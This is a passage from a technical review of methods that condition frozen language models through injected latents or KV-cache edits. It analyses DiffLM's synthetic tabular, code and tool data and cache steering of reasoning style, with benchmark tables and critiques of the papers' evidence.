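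This evidence is thin. It comes from one author testing one model on eight items, with little attempt to find out whether better tuning would have made the failed methods work. It does fit the expectation that a frozen model is unlikely to respond to a vector unlike anything it has processed before. LlaMaVAE suggests that training the injector can overcome this, since its learned projection worked on sentences outside its training data. But that projection was trained on at least 11,000 sentences, and as many as 1.5 million, while Wind's value encoder was trained on only 68 facts. The small amount of training data may explain as much of the failure as the frozen weights do.

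## DiffLM: generating tables, code and tool descriptions from a sampled latent

Optimus let its decoder adapt to the latent vector, and none of its output had to fit a schema. DiffLM instead uses a frozen decoder, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct, and most of its output is JSON. Zhou and colleagues, from ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, first released DiffLM in 2024 and published the final version at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

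DiffLM's task is to take ten or thirty thousand real records and produce new ones that could have come from the same source, without copying any. Researchers use such synthetic data to enlarge training sets or to replace private data. DiffLM gets no written instruction while it generates, so the injected vectors have to supply the field names, the punctuation and the right mix of values across many records.

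In DiffLM, Mistral generates the text one token at a time as usual, and diffusion produces only the latent vector. The name is a little misleading, because "diffusion language model" usually means a model that generates the text itself by removing noise.

### Two earlier table generators

Borisov and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*, introduced GReaT, which turns each row of a table into a sentence such as "age is 29, workclass is Private", shuffles the order of the columns, and fine-tunes GPT-2 on the sentences with the ordinary next-token objective. A user can fix the values of any subset of columns and let the model fill in the rest, for example to generate records of women aged 61. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), GReaT's data are more useful for training other models than data from most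 competing methods, but sampling is slow.

TabSyn, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space*, uses no language model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each row into a latent, and a diffusion model learns to generate new latents. This approach came from image generation, where *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) ran diffusion on compressed data to save computing power. TabSyn's decoder has a separate output for each column, which produces either a number or one of that column's known categories. A generated row therefore cannot lack a column or contain an unknown category, but the same design prevents TabSyn from writing code or tool descriptions. In December 2025, *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* still described TabSyn as state of the art.

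DiffLM keeps TabSyn's latent diffusion and its training schedule, and replaces the column outputs with a frozen language model.

### From a census record to 64 vectors

One of the real Adult rows that Zhou and colleagues print describes a 29-year-old self-employed American man with a vocational degree and a clerical job, who earns at most $50,000. The software first writes the row as JSON, shortened here:

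`{"age": 29, "workclass": "Self-emp-not-inc", "education": "Assoc-voc", ..., "income": "<=50K"}`

BERT, the encoder, converts this text into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension. Training then draws a latent vector from that distribution:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), turns $z$ into a soft prompt $H$ of 64 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, the size of a Mistral embedding. The vectors go before the marker that opens every Mistral input. Mistral then assigns a probability to each token of the original record, given $H$ and the tokens before it. For a record $s$, training maximises

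$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p\big(s_t \mid H(z),\, s_{<t}\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The gradient passes back through all of Mistral's layers but changes only BERT and the MLP.

Optimus raised the weight $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in repeated cycles. DiffLM starts at 0.1 and lowers it towards 0.001 whenever reconstruction stops improving, a rule taken from TabSyn. At 0.1, ten extra units of KL divergence must buy at least one unit of better reconstruction. At 0.001, the encoder can spend a thousand units for the same gain. On Adult, a cyclical schedule rising to 0.2 gave a column error of 16.79%, compared with 9.74% for the falling one. (Column error averages the differences between the real and generated distributions of each column, using the two distances described earlier.)

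DiffLM can store the structure of a record in both the MLP's weights and the latent $z$. If the MLP ignored $z$ and always produced the same 64 vectors, those vectors would be an ordinary soft prompt, which might be enough to make Mistral write JSON in the format of the Adult dataset. If so, $z$ is needed only to choose which record to write. The field names and braces are the same in every record, so they probably come mainly from the MLP's weights. A trained soft prompt with ordinary random sampling can also produce varied records, so comparing DiffLM with one would show how much $z$ adds. Zhou and colleagues do not include that baseline.

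### Why sampling from a bell curve failed

When DiffLM generates a new record, there is no text for BERT to encode into a latent. An ordinary VAE would sample the latent from its prior, a standard normal distribution. Zhou and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and often got text unrelated to the training data.

The likely reason is that the encoder's latents don't follow the standard bell curve, and lowering $\beta$ lets them move further from it. Suppose that in one dimension the low earners cluster around −3 and the high earners around 3. About 95% of draws from the standard bell curve fall between −2 and 2, in the gap between the clusters, so the MLP and Mistral would usually be decoding latents unlike any used in training.

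Zhang, Zhang and colleagues accept this mismatch on purpose. A second model learns where the latents actually are, so the encoder can concentrate on reconstruction. With the VAE finished, they take the latent $z_0$ of every training record, add noise of a random strength $t$, and train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise:

$$z_t = z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

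To generate, they start from pure noise at a large $t$ and run the process backwards:

$$dz_t = -2t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2t}\,d\omega_t, \qquad \nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{t}$$

Here $\omega_t$ is a source of fresh random noise. Each backward step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller random disturbance. (DiffLM's version of the equation has a coefficient of 1 in place of the 2. This looks like a slip, since that coefficient belongs to the variant without fresh noise.)

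In the example with two clusters, a noisy point at 2 with noise strength 2 is about twenty times as likely to have started in the cluster at 3 as in the one at −3, so the best guess for its clean value is about 2.7. The next steps move the point in that direction, and it settles inside the cluster at 3 as the noise shrinks. TabSyn needs fewer than 20 such steps.

DiffLM then passes the finished latent through the MLP, and Mistral generates a record. One published example describes a 53-year-old woman from Canada with some college education, who works for local government and earns at most $50,000. Another describes a 24-year-old man whose employer and occupation are both "?", which marks a missing value in the Adult dataset. These two fields are usually missing together in the real data, so the model seems to have learned this relation between columns.

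The printed rows are poor evidence about proportions, though. About nine in ten people in the real file are from the United States, but none of DiffLM's five people are, and three are from Canada. Only one of the five "real" rows shown for comparison describes an American, so the rows were probably not chosen at random.

### Soft prompt, memory and embedding

Zhou and colleagues kept the decoder frozen, repeated Optimus's comparison of memory and embedding injection, and added their soft prompt as a third method. They trained each version on the Adult dataset and generated new records. Then they trained XGBoost, a standard classifier, on the generated records and measured how well it predicted income for real people. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

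| Route for the latent | AUC on real test data | Column error |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.906 | 9.74% |
| Memory injection | 0.875 | 17.05% |
| Embedding injection | no usable result | no usable result |

Embedding injection stopped improving at a reconstruction loss of about 3.6. If this is the usual average per token, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens at each step, which is very poor for text as repetitive as JSON. Embedding injection adds one vector to every token, which moves the whole input away from the embeddings Mistral's frozen layers were trained on. In Optimus, GPT-2's weights could learn to interpret the shifted embeddings, and embedding injection worked, though less well than memory injection.

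Memory injection came close to the soft prompt in reconstruction loss but generated much worse tables. A low reconstruction loss shows that the decoder can recover a record from the latent encoded from it, but generation uses sampled latents, where small errors can shift whole columns. The soft prompt's keys and values also come from Mistral's own weights, so later layers may be able to use them more easily, which would fit Wind's results with injected facts.

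The test covers one dataset, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The listed settings include the size of the soft prompt but not of the memory, so the soft prompt may have had more capacity. The test is reasonable evidence against adding a latent to the embeddings of a frozen model, but weaker evidence that soft prompts beat memory in general.

### Five tables

The main comparison uses five public datasets: Adult (income), Default (missed credit card payments), Magic (telescope signals), Shoppers (online purchases) and Beijing (air pollution). The first number in each cell below is the AUC of a model trained on the generated data, except for Beijing, where it is the model's prediction error (lower is better). The second number is the column error in percent.

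| Dataset | Real records | DiffLM | GReaT | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.927 | 0.906 / 9.74 | 0.913 / 12.12 | 0.915 / 0.58 |
| Default | 0.770 | 0.794 / 9.06 | 0.755 / 19.94 | 0.764 / 0.85 |
| Magic | 0.946 | 0.917 / 7.53 | 0.888 / 16.16 | 0.938 / 0.88 |
| Shoppers | 0.926 | 0.915 / 10.07 | 0.902 / 14.51 | 0.920 / 1.43 |
| Beijing (lower is better) | 0.423 | 0.696 / 6.35 | 0.653 / 8.25 | 0.582 / 1.12 |

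DiffLM has a lower column error than GReaT on all five tables. Predictors trained on its data do better than those trained on GReaT's on three tables, and worse on Adult and Beijing. DiffLM used Mistral, which is far larger than GReaT's GPT-2, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the latent and how much from the larger model.

DiffLM beats TabSyn only on the prediction test for Default, and its errors on column distributions are 6 to 17 times as large. Zhou and colleagues describe the two as on a par, which is fair for predictive accuracy on most of the tables but not for column distributions. They also argue, correctly, that DiffLM is a general method and TabSyn is specialised for tables, but TabSyn is the better choice for someone who only needs a table.

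Comparing Mistral with and without the latent is a better test of the latent itself. Prompted with five example rows from Adult, Mistral generated records with a column error of 29.22%, and a classifier trained on them reached an AUC of 0.803. With the latent, the column error was 9.74% and the AUC was 0.906. Column error also fell on the other four datasets. GPT-4 with five examples did no better than prompted Mistral on Adult, with a column error of 32.55%. Five rows cannot show the proportions of values in a table of 29,304 rows, so a trained module has a large advantage over prompting here.

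DiffLM's most surprising result is on Default, where a predictor trained on its data beat one trained on the real records. A version with Llama 3 8B as the decoder also beat the real data there, at 0.785, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the language model adds knowledge that the records lack. The generator may also smooth out noise that would mislead the classifier. A more worrying possibility is that the language models were pretrained on the dataset, including its test rows. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) warns that synthesis benchmarks often rely on small, well-known datasets and recommends checking for contamination. Adding DiffLM's records to the real ones raised accuracy on Default and Shoppers and lowered it on the other three datasets.

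*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* also recommends comparing generators with a trivial one that resamples the training data. That generator would have almost no column error and train nearly as good a predictor as the real data, but it would produce nothing new. Zhou and colleagues check for copying by measuring the distance from each generated record to the closest training record. On Beijing and Default, DiffLM's distances resembled TabSyn's, so neither seems to copy much more than the other. Zhou and colleagues also compared DiffLM with SMOTE, a 2002 method that interpolates between neighbouring real rows. SMOTE had a lower column error than DiffLM on all five tables and trained better predictors on Magic and Beijing.

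### Python code

TabSyn cannot generate programs, so DiffLM's generality should be an advantage for code. Zhou and colleagues trained DiffLM on 24,813 Python snippets, without the requests that had prompted them, and used it to generate the same number of new ones. They then further trained the base version of Mistral 7B for three passes over either the real or the generated code. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved within one attempt or within a hundred on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems.

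| Model | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 27.79 | 56.37 | 37.31 | 59.65 |
| After training on real code | 28.58 | 54.24 | 27.15 | 48.14 |
| After training on DiffLM code | 35.37 | 54.38 | 32.70 | 47.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, for comparison | 36.09 | 64.18 | 38.45 | 59.17 |

Training on DiffLM's code gave better results than training on real code when the model had one attempt at each problem. With a hundred attempts, the results were about equal, and in both cases the model solved fewer problems than before training, especially on MBPP. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral showed a similar pattern on MBPP. Training on DiffLM's code raised its one-attempt score from 43.38 to 44.42 but lowered its hundred-attempt score from 69.09 to 55.70.

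The gain on HumanEval may not come from the latent. DiffLM's decoder is Mistral 7B Instruct, which scores 36.09, and the model trained on its output is the weaker base version, which scored 35.37 after training. Training a weaker model on text from a stronger one usually transfers some of the stronger model's ability. Isolating the latent's effect would require a third training set that the Instruct model wrote from ordinary prompts.

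DiffLM keeps the generator's weights frozen, but synthetic data are usually used to train a model, and that training changes the model's weights. Here, the model trained on DiffLM's output lost 4.6 points on MBPP.

### Tool descriptions

The tool experiment used ToolBench, a collection of descriptions of online services that other programs can call. GPT-4 gave DiffLM's individual descriptions higher scores than the real ones. Three human judges with computer science backgrounds compared 100 random pairs from the same categories and preferred DiffLM's description in 88% of cases and the real one in 6%.

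The result reversed when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare all the real tools in a category with all the generated ones. GPT-4 chose the real set 64.9% of the time and DiffLM's 28.3%. The instructions put coverage first, meaning which set had more of the functions the category needs.

The two results are compatible. Mistral writes clear descriptions, which helps when a judge compares two side by side, but a set of clear descriptions can still repeat the same few functions and omit others. Similarly, in the tables, individual records look fine but the columns are off by 6 to 10%. The judges also rated only the text, so they might prefer a well-written description of a service that does not exist, even though a program could not use it.

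### The case against SFT and RLHF

Zhou and colleagues claim in only one sentence, in an appendix, that SFT and RLHF are expensive and may weaken a model. The only evidence of their own is one experiment in which they applied GReaT's fine-tuning to Mistral.

The fine-tuned model produced poor samples. One printed sample begins with "income is <=50K", as a GReaT sentence could, then turns into an explanation of how to write an IF formula in Excel. The next turns into an SQL query that selects customers by income and credit score. Neither contains a census record. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting, destroying the model's existing knowledge without teaching it the table.

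The samples don't fit that explanation well. The Excel formula is correct, the SQL is sensible, and the prose around them is fluent. A model that had lost its general knowledge would be unlikely to produce any of this. The output looks more like that of a Mistral model that fine-tuning had barely changed, continuing a fragment about income. Both samples probably start with income because GReaT's software begins each row with a value from that column.

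There are possible causes other than forgetting. Zhou and colleagues used exactly the settings that GReaT uses for GPT-2, and a learning rate that suits a small model may not suit one with 7 billion parameters. Another possible cause is GReaT's random column order, since Adult's 15 columns can appear in about 1.3 trillion orders. *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation* criticises GReaT for this random ordering. Testing Mistral on a few questions from a standard benchmark before and after training would have helped to distinguish these causes from forgetting, but Zhou and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't try RLHF, so their work provides no experimental support for the claim about it.

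The evidence on training time is better but still limited. Training GReaT on Adult with Mistral took about 50 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with about 7 hours for DiffLM. A saving makes sense because DiffLM does not compute or store updates for 7 billion weights. However, the comparison leaves out LoRA, which also avoids most of that work.

Both runs also made 200 passes over the data, GReaT's default for GPT-2. Each pass took about 15 minutes for GReaT and 2 for DiffLM. In the code experiment, the same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three passes, which would take 45 minutes at GReaT's speed. Three passes might be too few to learn the distribution of a table, but GReaT's 50 hours depend heavily on the 200-pass default, which was not chosen for Mistral.

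### How much control the latent gives

DiffLM doesn't guarantee the format of its output, so Zhou and colleagues have to filter out incomplete records. They apply the same filter to the competing methods but don't report how many of DiffLM's records it removes. If one record in ten failed, you would have to generate about 11% more records to replace those removed. The filter can also distort the distribution of the data if some kinds of record fail more often than others.

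Records with all their columns can still break the schema. One of the five printed DiffLM rows gives a person's race as "Asian-Pacific-Islander". The category in the Adult dataset is "Asian-Pac-Islander", which appears correctly in another DiffLM row. The frozen model apparently expanded the abbreviation. A program that counts people by category would treat the expanded label as a new group. Masking invalid tokens during generation, as in guided decoding, would prevent both faults and work alongside a soft prompt.

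The appendix attributes the preserved structure to the language model's ability to follow instructions. But DiffLM generates without instructions, so the structure must come from the trained injector and Mistral's existing ability to produce JSON.

The only control tested in the DiffLM paper is the choice of dataset, although the paper calls the method controllable. A user can draw more records from the learned distribution, but has no tested way to request a particular age or income, strengthen one property, or combine two latents. GReaT lets the user fix the values of any columns. TabSyn can fill in missing values without retraining, which is easier because each column has its own part of the latent. DiffLM compresses the whole record into a single $z$, so no part of $z$ is known to represent the age.

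The latent space may allow finer control. In two-dimensional plots, latents from the Adult dataset cluster by income class, and those from the Beijing dataset shift gradually from low to high pollution. Sampling only from a high-income cluster might produce only records of high earners, though nobody has shown that it does.

An operator can keep one copy of Mistral and swap between modules, such as one for census records and one for tools. But each new dataset or decoder needs its own encoder, injector and diffusion model. With Llama 3 in place of Mistral, column error fell from 10.07% to 6.93% on Shoppers but rose from 6.35% to 10.11% on Beijing.

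### Similar injectors in 2026

Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, found a way to keep the latent when the decoder changes. They represent each person with 128 numbers learned from that person's posts, and a small adapter turns these into 24 soft-prompt vectors for a frozen Qwen2.5-3B. To stop the adapter from ignoring the latent, part of the training objective requires a person's own latent to predict their posts better than someone else's does.

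The researchers asked the model interview questions and had a classifier infer the person's Myers-Briggs type from its answers. The AUC was 0.782, compared with 0.656 when the prompt contained five of the person's posts. On the Big Five, a personality scale with better scientific support, the signal was weak for every method. They then kept the latents fixed and trained only a new adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 0.592, compared with 0.492 with another person's latent. Some of the information in the latent therefore carries over to a different model, but much of it is lost.

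Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar injector in *Generation-Augmented Generation* to supply specialist knowledge. For each question, a small expert model generates background information, and a trained projector compresses its hidden states into four vectors for a frozen Qwen3-8B. On questions about catalytic materials, the answers scored 69.11 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 57.50 for the unaided model, 67.08 for LoRA and 70.15 for full fine-tuning.

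They also measured general knowledge, which DiffLM's evaluation omits:

| Method | Correct answers on six general question sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 42.16% |
| With Generation-Augmented Generation | 42.35% |
| After LoRA fine-tuning on the specialist questions | 37.72% |
| With an ordinary soft prompt trained on the same questions | 35.64% |

The result in the second row comes mostly from a router, which identifies general questions with 99.65% accuracy and sends them to the plain model with no vectors attached. It therefore doesn't prove that injected latents leave general ability intact. A LoRA module kept separate from the model's weights could sit behind the same router and get the same protection.

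The soft prompt in the last row is the method most similar to DiffLM's module. It left every weight frozen, but the model still lost 6.5 points while the prompt was active, compared with 4.4 for LoRA. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which counts only exact matches and so gives zero to a correct answer in a longer sentence.

In *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026), the injected vectors depend on both a collection of documents and the question. With sixteen of these vectors, a frozen Qwen3-8B judged factual claims with 84.33% accuracy, compared with 80.43% when it had the full documents. On questions about short medical abstracts, it scored 59% with the vectors and 69% with the best text-based method. Compression probably loses exact wording, which would matter for a schema whose field names must be reproduced exactly.

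Standard serving software can already run injectors of this type. In *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put placeholder tokens in the prompt and replaced their embeddings with latent vectors before the first layer. This worked in the widely used inference engines SGLang and vLLM without changes to the model. As a check, they injected the embeddings of ordinary words and got the same output as when they entered the words as text. Because the vectors are part of the input, an operator could in principle serve census records to one user and tool descriptions to another from the same copy of the model.

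## Cache steering: changing the form of reasoning with one edit to the KV cache

DiffLM needs a training run for every new dataset, but the method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. The researchers compute a vector from example prompts and add it to the KV cache once, before the model starts its answer. They aim to control the form of an explanation, such as numbered steps or an analogy, and mostly use chat models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters.

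### From paired prompts to one edit

To get a model to show its working, the researchers build pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same few solved questions, followed by the same new question and the marker that opens the model's turn. In the positive prompt, the solved questions come with reasoning written by GPT-4o, while in the negative prompt they have only final answers.

The model processes both prompts, and at each layer $l$ the researchers record the key $k$ and the value $v$ of the last token. They then average the differences over $N$ pairs:

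$$S^k_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(k^+_{l,i} - k^-_{l,i}\big), \qquad S^v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v^+_{l,i} - v^-_{l,i}\big)$$

Averaging should cancel what is specific to each question and leave a direction that represents step-by-step reasoning. The main experiments used 100 to 400 pairs.

To steer an answer, the software lets the model process the user's prompt as usual, with no examples in it. It then changes the cached key and value at one position, in every layer:

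$$K^*_l = K_l + c^k S^k_l, \qquad V^*_l = V_l + c^v S^v_l$$

The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength. Generation then continues normally from the edited cache.

The researchers edit the cache entry for the last token of the original prompt, which plays the same role as the token that supplied the vector. The model predicts the first word of its answer while processing the last prompt token, so an edit to that token's entry would come too late to affect that word. The researchers therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, and edit the entry before it.

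The end of the prompt is probably a good place to edit the cache. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed one field of a prompt at a time and found that the field's own keys and values accounted for under 1% of the resulting decision. The model had already stored its conclusions at later tokens, so editing the cached entry of an early word may do very little.

In almost all the main experiments $c^k$ was 0, while $c^v$ ranged from 1 to 10, so the method as tested is mainly an edit to values. Its immediate effect is easy to work out. If a later token gives the edited position a share $A$ of its attention, then for a fixed query

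$$\text{new output} = \text{old output} + A\,c^v S^v_l$$

If the edited token receives 5% of the attention and the coefficient is 6, the output moves by $0.3\,S^v_l$. The edit leaves the attention on the other tokens unchanged, whereas a memory slot reduces it for each of them. The effect should still weaken over a long text, as with a slot.

### Build-up across layers and tokens

Steering methods more often add a vector to the hidden states at every token the model generates. Belitsky and colleagues argue that this lets small changes compound. A change at layer 10 passes through all the layers above it. The next token gets the vector again and also attends to tokens the vector has already altered.

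No later layer processes a cached key or value again, so changing the layer 10 entry leaves the layer 11 entry at that position unchanged. The researchers conclude that they can edit every layer without one edit feeding into the next, and they say this eliminates the build-up.

That is right for the edited position but not for the new tokens. A new token picks up the layer 10 edit through attention, carries it into layer 11, and attends to another edited value there. Its own keys and values then enter the cache, where later tokens attend to them. A single edit probably reduces the build-up but can't remove it.

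The researchers also tested different settings on Llama-3.2-1B, using ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.7% with 100 to 1,000 pairs. Changing $c^k$ from 0 to 0.4 made little difference. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% when $c^v$ was 6 and fell below 52% when $c^v$ exceeded 8.

The method is stable in the sense that no setting made the model's score collapse. But scores vary between settings by as much as steering improves them, and some fall below the 53.67% that the same model scored without steering in the main experiment.

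### Five styles of reasoning

The most direct evidence about structure comes from a small experiment with SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model. The researchers wrote reasoning for 20 ARC-Challenge training questions, each in five styles. They extracted one vector per style and applied each vector to 20 test questions.

| Style | Intended form | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise reasoning | "Step 1: … Step 2: …" | 95% |
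| Causal chain | "If …, then … Therefore …" | 95% |
| Analogy | "This is similar to … Thus, …" | 90% |
| Strategy, then execution | "Strategy: … Solution: …" | 35% |
| Annotated deduction | "[Premise] → [Inference]" | 15% |

Swapping one vector for another clearly changed the layout of the answer, but the numbers are rough. With 20 questions, a score of 95% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The paper's appendix also gives different figures for the weak styles, with matches in about half of the answers for strategy and execution and one in ten for annotated deduction. The ranking is the same in both sets of figures, but Belitsky and colleagues don't explain how they judged a match, which matters more given the discrepancy.

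They suggest that annotated deduction failed because this format was rare in the model's training text. Many answers started with a word in square brackets, as in "[Farms] in Wyoming were", and then reverted to ordinary prose. This would fit Petrov and colleagues' argument that vectors in the attention memory elicit abilities a frozen model already has.

But nobody tested this explanation, and there is at least one other. A fixed vector may be poorly suited to this format, as it would be to nested JSON, because the brackets and arrows have to appear at particular positions. Putting a few examples of the format in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model then followed the format correctly, the problem would be the vector.

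In the strategy and execution style, every answer opened with "Strategy:", but half of them repeated the word in a loop. The researchers attribute this to a vector that was too strong, rather than to rarity, since they hadn't tuned the coefficients for each style.

The opening words may matter a lot in the successful styles too. All the analogies began with "Just like", and a model that has written "Step 1:" is likely to write "Step 2:" even without steering. Sinii and colleagues found that much of one steering vector's benefit came from the first word of the answer. Adding the opening words to the prompt, with no vector, would show whether the same is true here. The experiment also lacks the obvious baseline of asking for the style in the prompt.

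A steered answer can have the intended form and still be wrong. When the model steered towards analogy was asked what happens if a planet starts to rotate faster, its answer began with the claim that planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores. This is weak evidence that steering reduces accuracy, because the unsteered model scores 24% on these questions, about the same as guessing.

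### Accuracy and length

Larger models provide better evidence on ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three Llama models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition problems. The prompt in the third column is "Let's think step by step".

| Test and model | No steering | Step-by-step prompt | Cache steering |
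|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.32 | 77.13 | 79.27 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.11 | 84.98 | 85.58 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-70B | 93.00 | 92.91 | 93.52 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 68.54 | 71.57 | 67.17 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.34 | 77.56 | 75.81 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.1-70B | 40.40 | 44.95 | 44.95 |
| MATH (subset), Llama-3.1-70B | 66.22 | 62.68 | 73.63 |

Belitsky and colleagues also ran six small and medium models on four tests. Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 model-test combinations when the model always chose its most probable token, but in only 14 when it sampled. It beat the five-word step-by-step prompt in 13 of 24, so the edit helps accuracy about as much as the prompt does.

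The results for the 70-billion-parameter model look stronger, but the gain on GPQA Diamond is only nine more correct answers out of 198, and prompting the model to reason in steps produced the same gain. The MATH result is more interesting because the cache edit raised the score by seven points, while the prompt lowered it.

A plausible cause of the small losses on GSM8K is that models already show their working on school mathematics, so the vector has little to add. Steering lengthened Llama-3.2-3B's answers only from 171 to 179 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 190 to 301 on ARC-Challenge.

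Longer answers give the model more chances to move from a correct answer to a wrong one. Asked how the windshield wiper helped people, Llama-3.2-1B correctly chose safer driving in bad weather without the edit. With the edit, it reasoned at length that wipers saved drivers from stopping and restarting the engine, and concluded that they kept people from driving too fast. The paper also gives an example of the reverse.

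Longer answers also take more time. Averaged over the four tests, the edit lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 156 to 297 tokens. On an H100 GPU handling one request at a time, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without the edit, so an average answer would take about 3 seconds instead of 1.6. Steering at every token took about 15 milliseconds per token, but the extra time may partly reflect software, since adding one vector per token takes very little arithmetic and the researchers used an off-the-shelf Python library for it.

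The kind of reasoning that the vector is meant to produce helps on all these tests, and the researchers chose settings separately for each model and test. They didn't measure how the edit affects other tasks, such as translation or coding.

### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Belitsky and colleagues present cache steering as an "alternative to activation steering and fine-tuning", but none of their experiments includes a fine-tuned model. The style experiment doesn't seem to have a published replication. Several papers from 2026 cover parts of the comparison with fine-tuning, but they use other methods and tasks.

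Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, asked where a fine-tuned behaviour is located. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on twelve tasks, then had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's cache. If the behaviour appeared, the cache alone was enough to transfer it.

Conventions mostly transferred through the KV cache. When given the cache of a Qwen model that LoRA had trained to answer in German, the original model answered English questions in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the learning rate. Step-by-step reasoning also transferred. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the markers around the user's message, which are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may work like learned steering in these cases. These results are encouraging for cache steering, which edits one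 of those positions directly.

The result was the opposite for a private schema. One task was to turn lines from shipping manifests into JSON, with field names, unit conversions and codes that appeared only in the training data. The original model produced no correct records when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The scoring required every field to match, so some records may have been partly right. The fine-tuned model could still do the task with the original model's prompt cache, which means it relied mainly on its changed weights while generating.

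Even so, a frozen model may still be able to learn a schema. DiffLM's soft prompts reproduce the field names of a census file without instructions. Training a module for this purpose can evidently put more into a cache than ordinary fine-tuning leaves there.

*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) trained such a module and compared it directly with fine-tuning. The module is a prefix for a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. Like *Memory Inception* (2026), it adds new slots instead of editing old ones. On GPQA Diamond it reached 41.92%, better than both LoRA and full SFT, and its answers were 34% shorter than the SFT model's. On a harder mathematics competition, no method helped. The frozen model with the prefix stayed near its original 13%, while the fine-tuned models fell to about 10%, but the test is so short that this difference is only one or two questions.

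These results support leaving the weights frozen, but the method still needs training data and a training run. They provide little evidence about a vector made by averaging a few hundred prompts.

### Strengthening an instruction that is already there

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also makes a single edit to cached values, and compares it with trained models. It addresses cases where the system prompt conflicts with the user's instruction. In the attention heads that favour the user, the edit multiplies the values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. It can only strengthen words already in the prompt, whereas the vector of Belitsky and colleagues needs no instruction.

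On a simple set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 6.8% of the time without the edit and 83.5% with it. On a broader benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.8% with the edit, compared with 52.5% for a version trained for this purpose. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.3% with the edit and 46.5% with training. The trained models were also much better at resisting unsafe requests. Generation took 10.4 milliseconds per token with the edit and 10.3 without it.

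A cruder variant, which boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Some loss is unsurprising because the exam question is in the user message. Weakening the user message by a quarter instead of three quarters raised the score to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system instruction in 60.6% of conflicts.

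Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested both format and correctness, which matters more for structured output. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems with formatting requirements and scored the format and the answer separately. PASTA and SpotLight, in the table below, are earlier methods that shift attention towards the instruction at every step.

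| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Scaled keys with a check at each token | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no steering | 98.9% | 87.1% |

PASTA got the format almost perfect but lost 20 points of accuracy. Kang and Kim avoid this loss by multiplying the instruction's cached keys by 100 and then checking each token. If the steered model's top token is less than half as probable as the unsteered model's top token, they steer fewer layers and try again. This is more complex than a single edit and generates about 16% fewer tokens per second. Worked examples in the prompt did just as well on this test, though they did worse than key scaling on the others.

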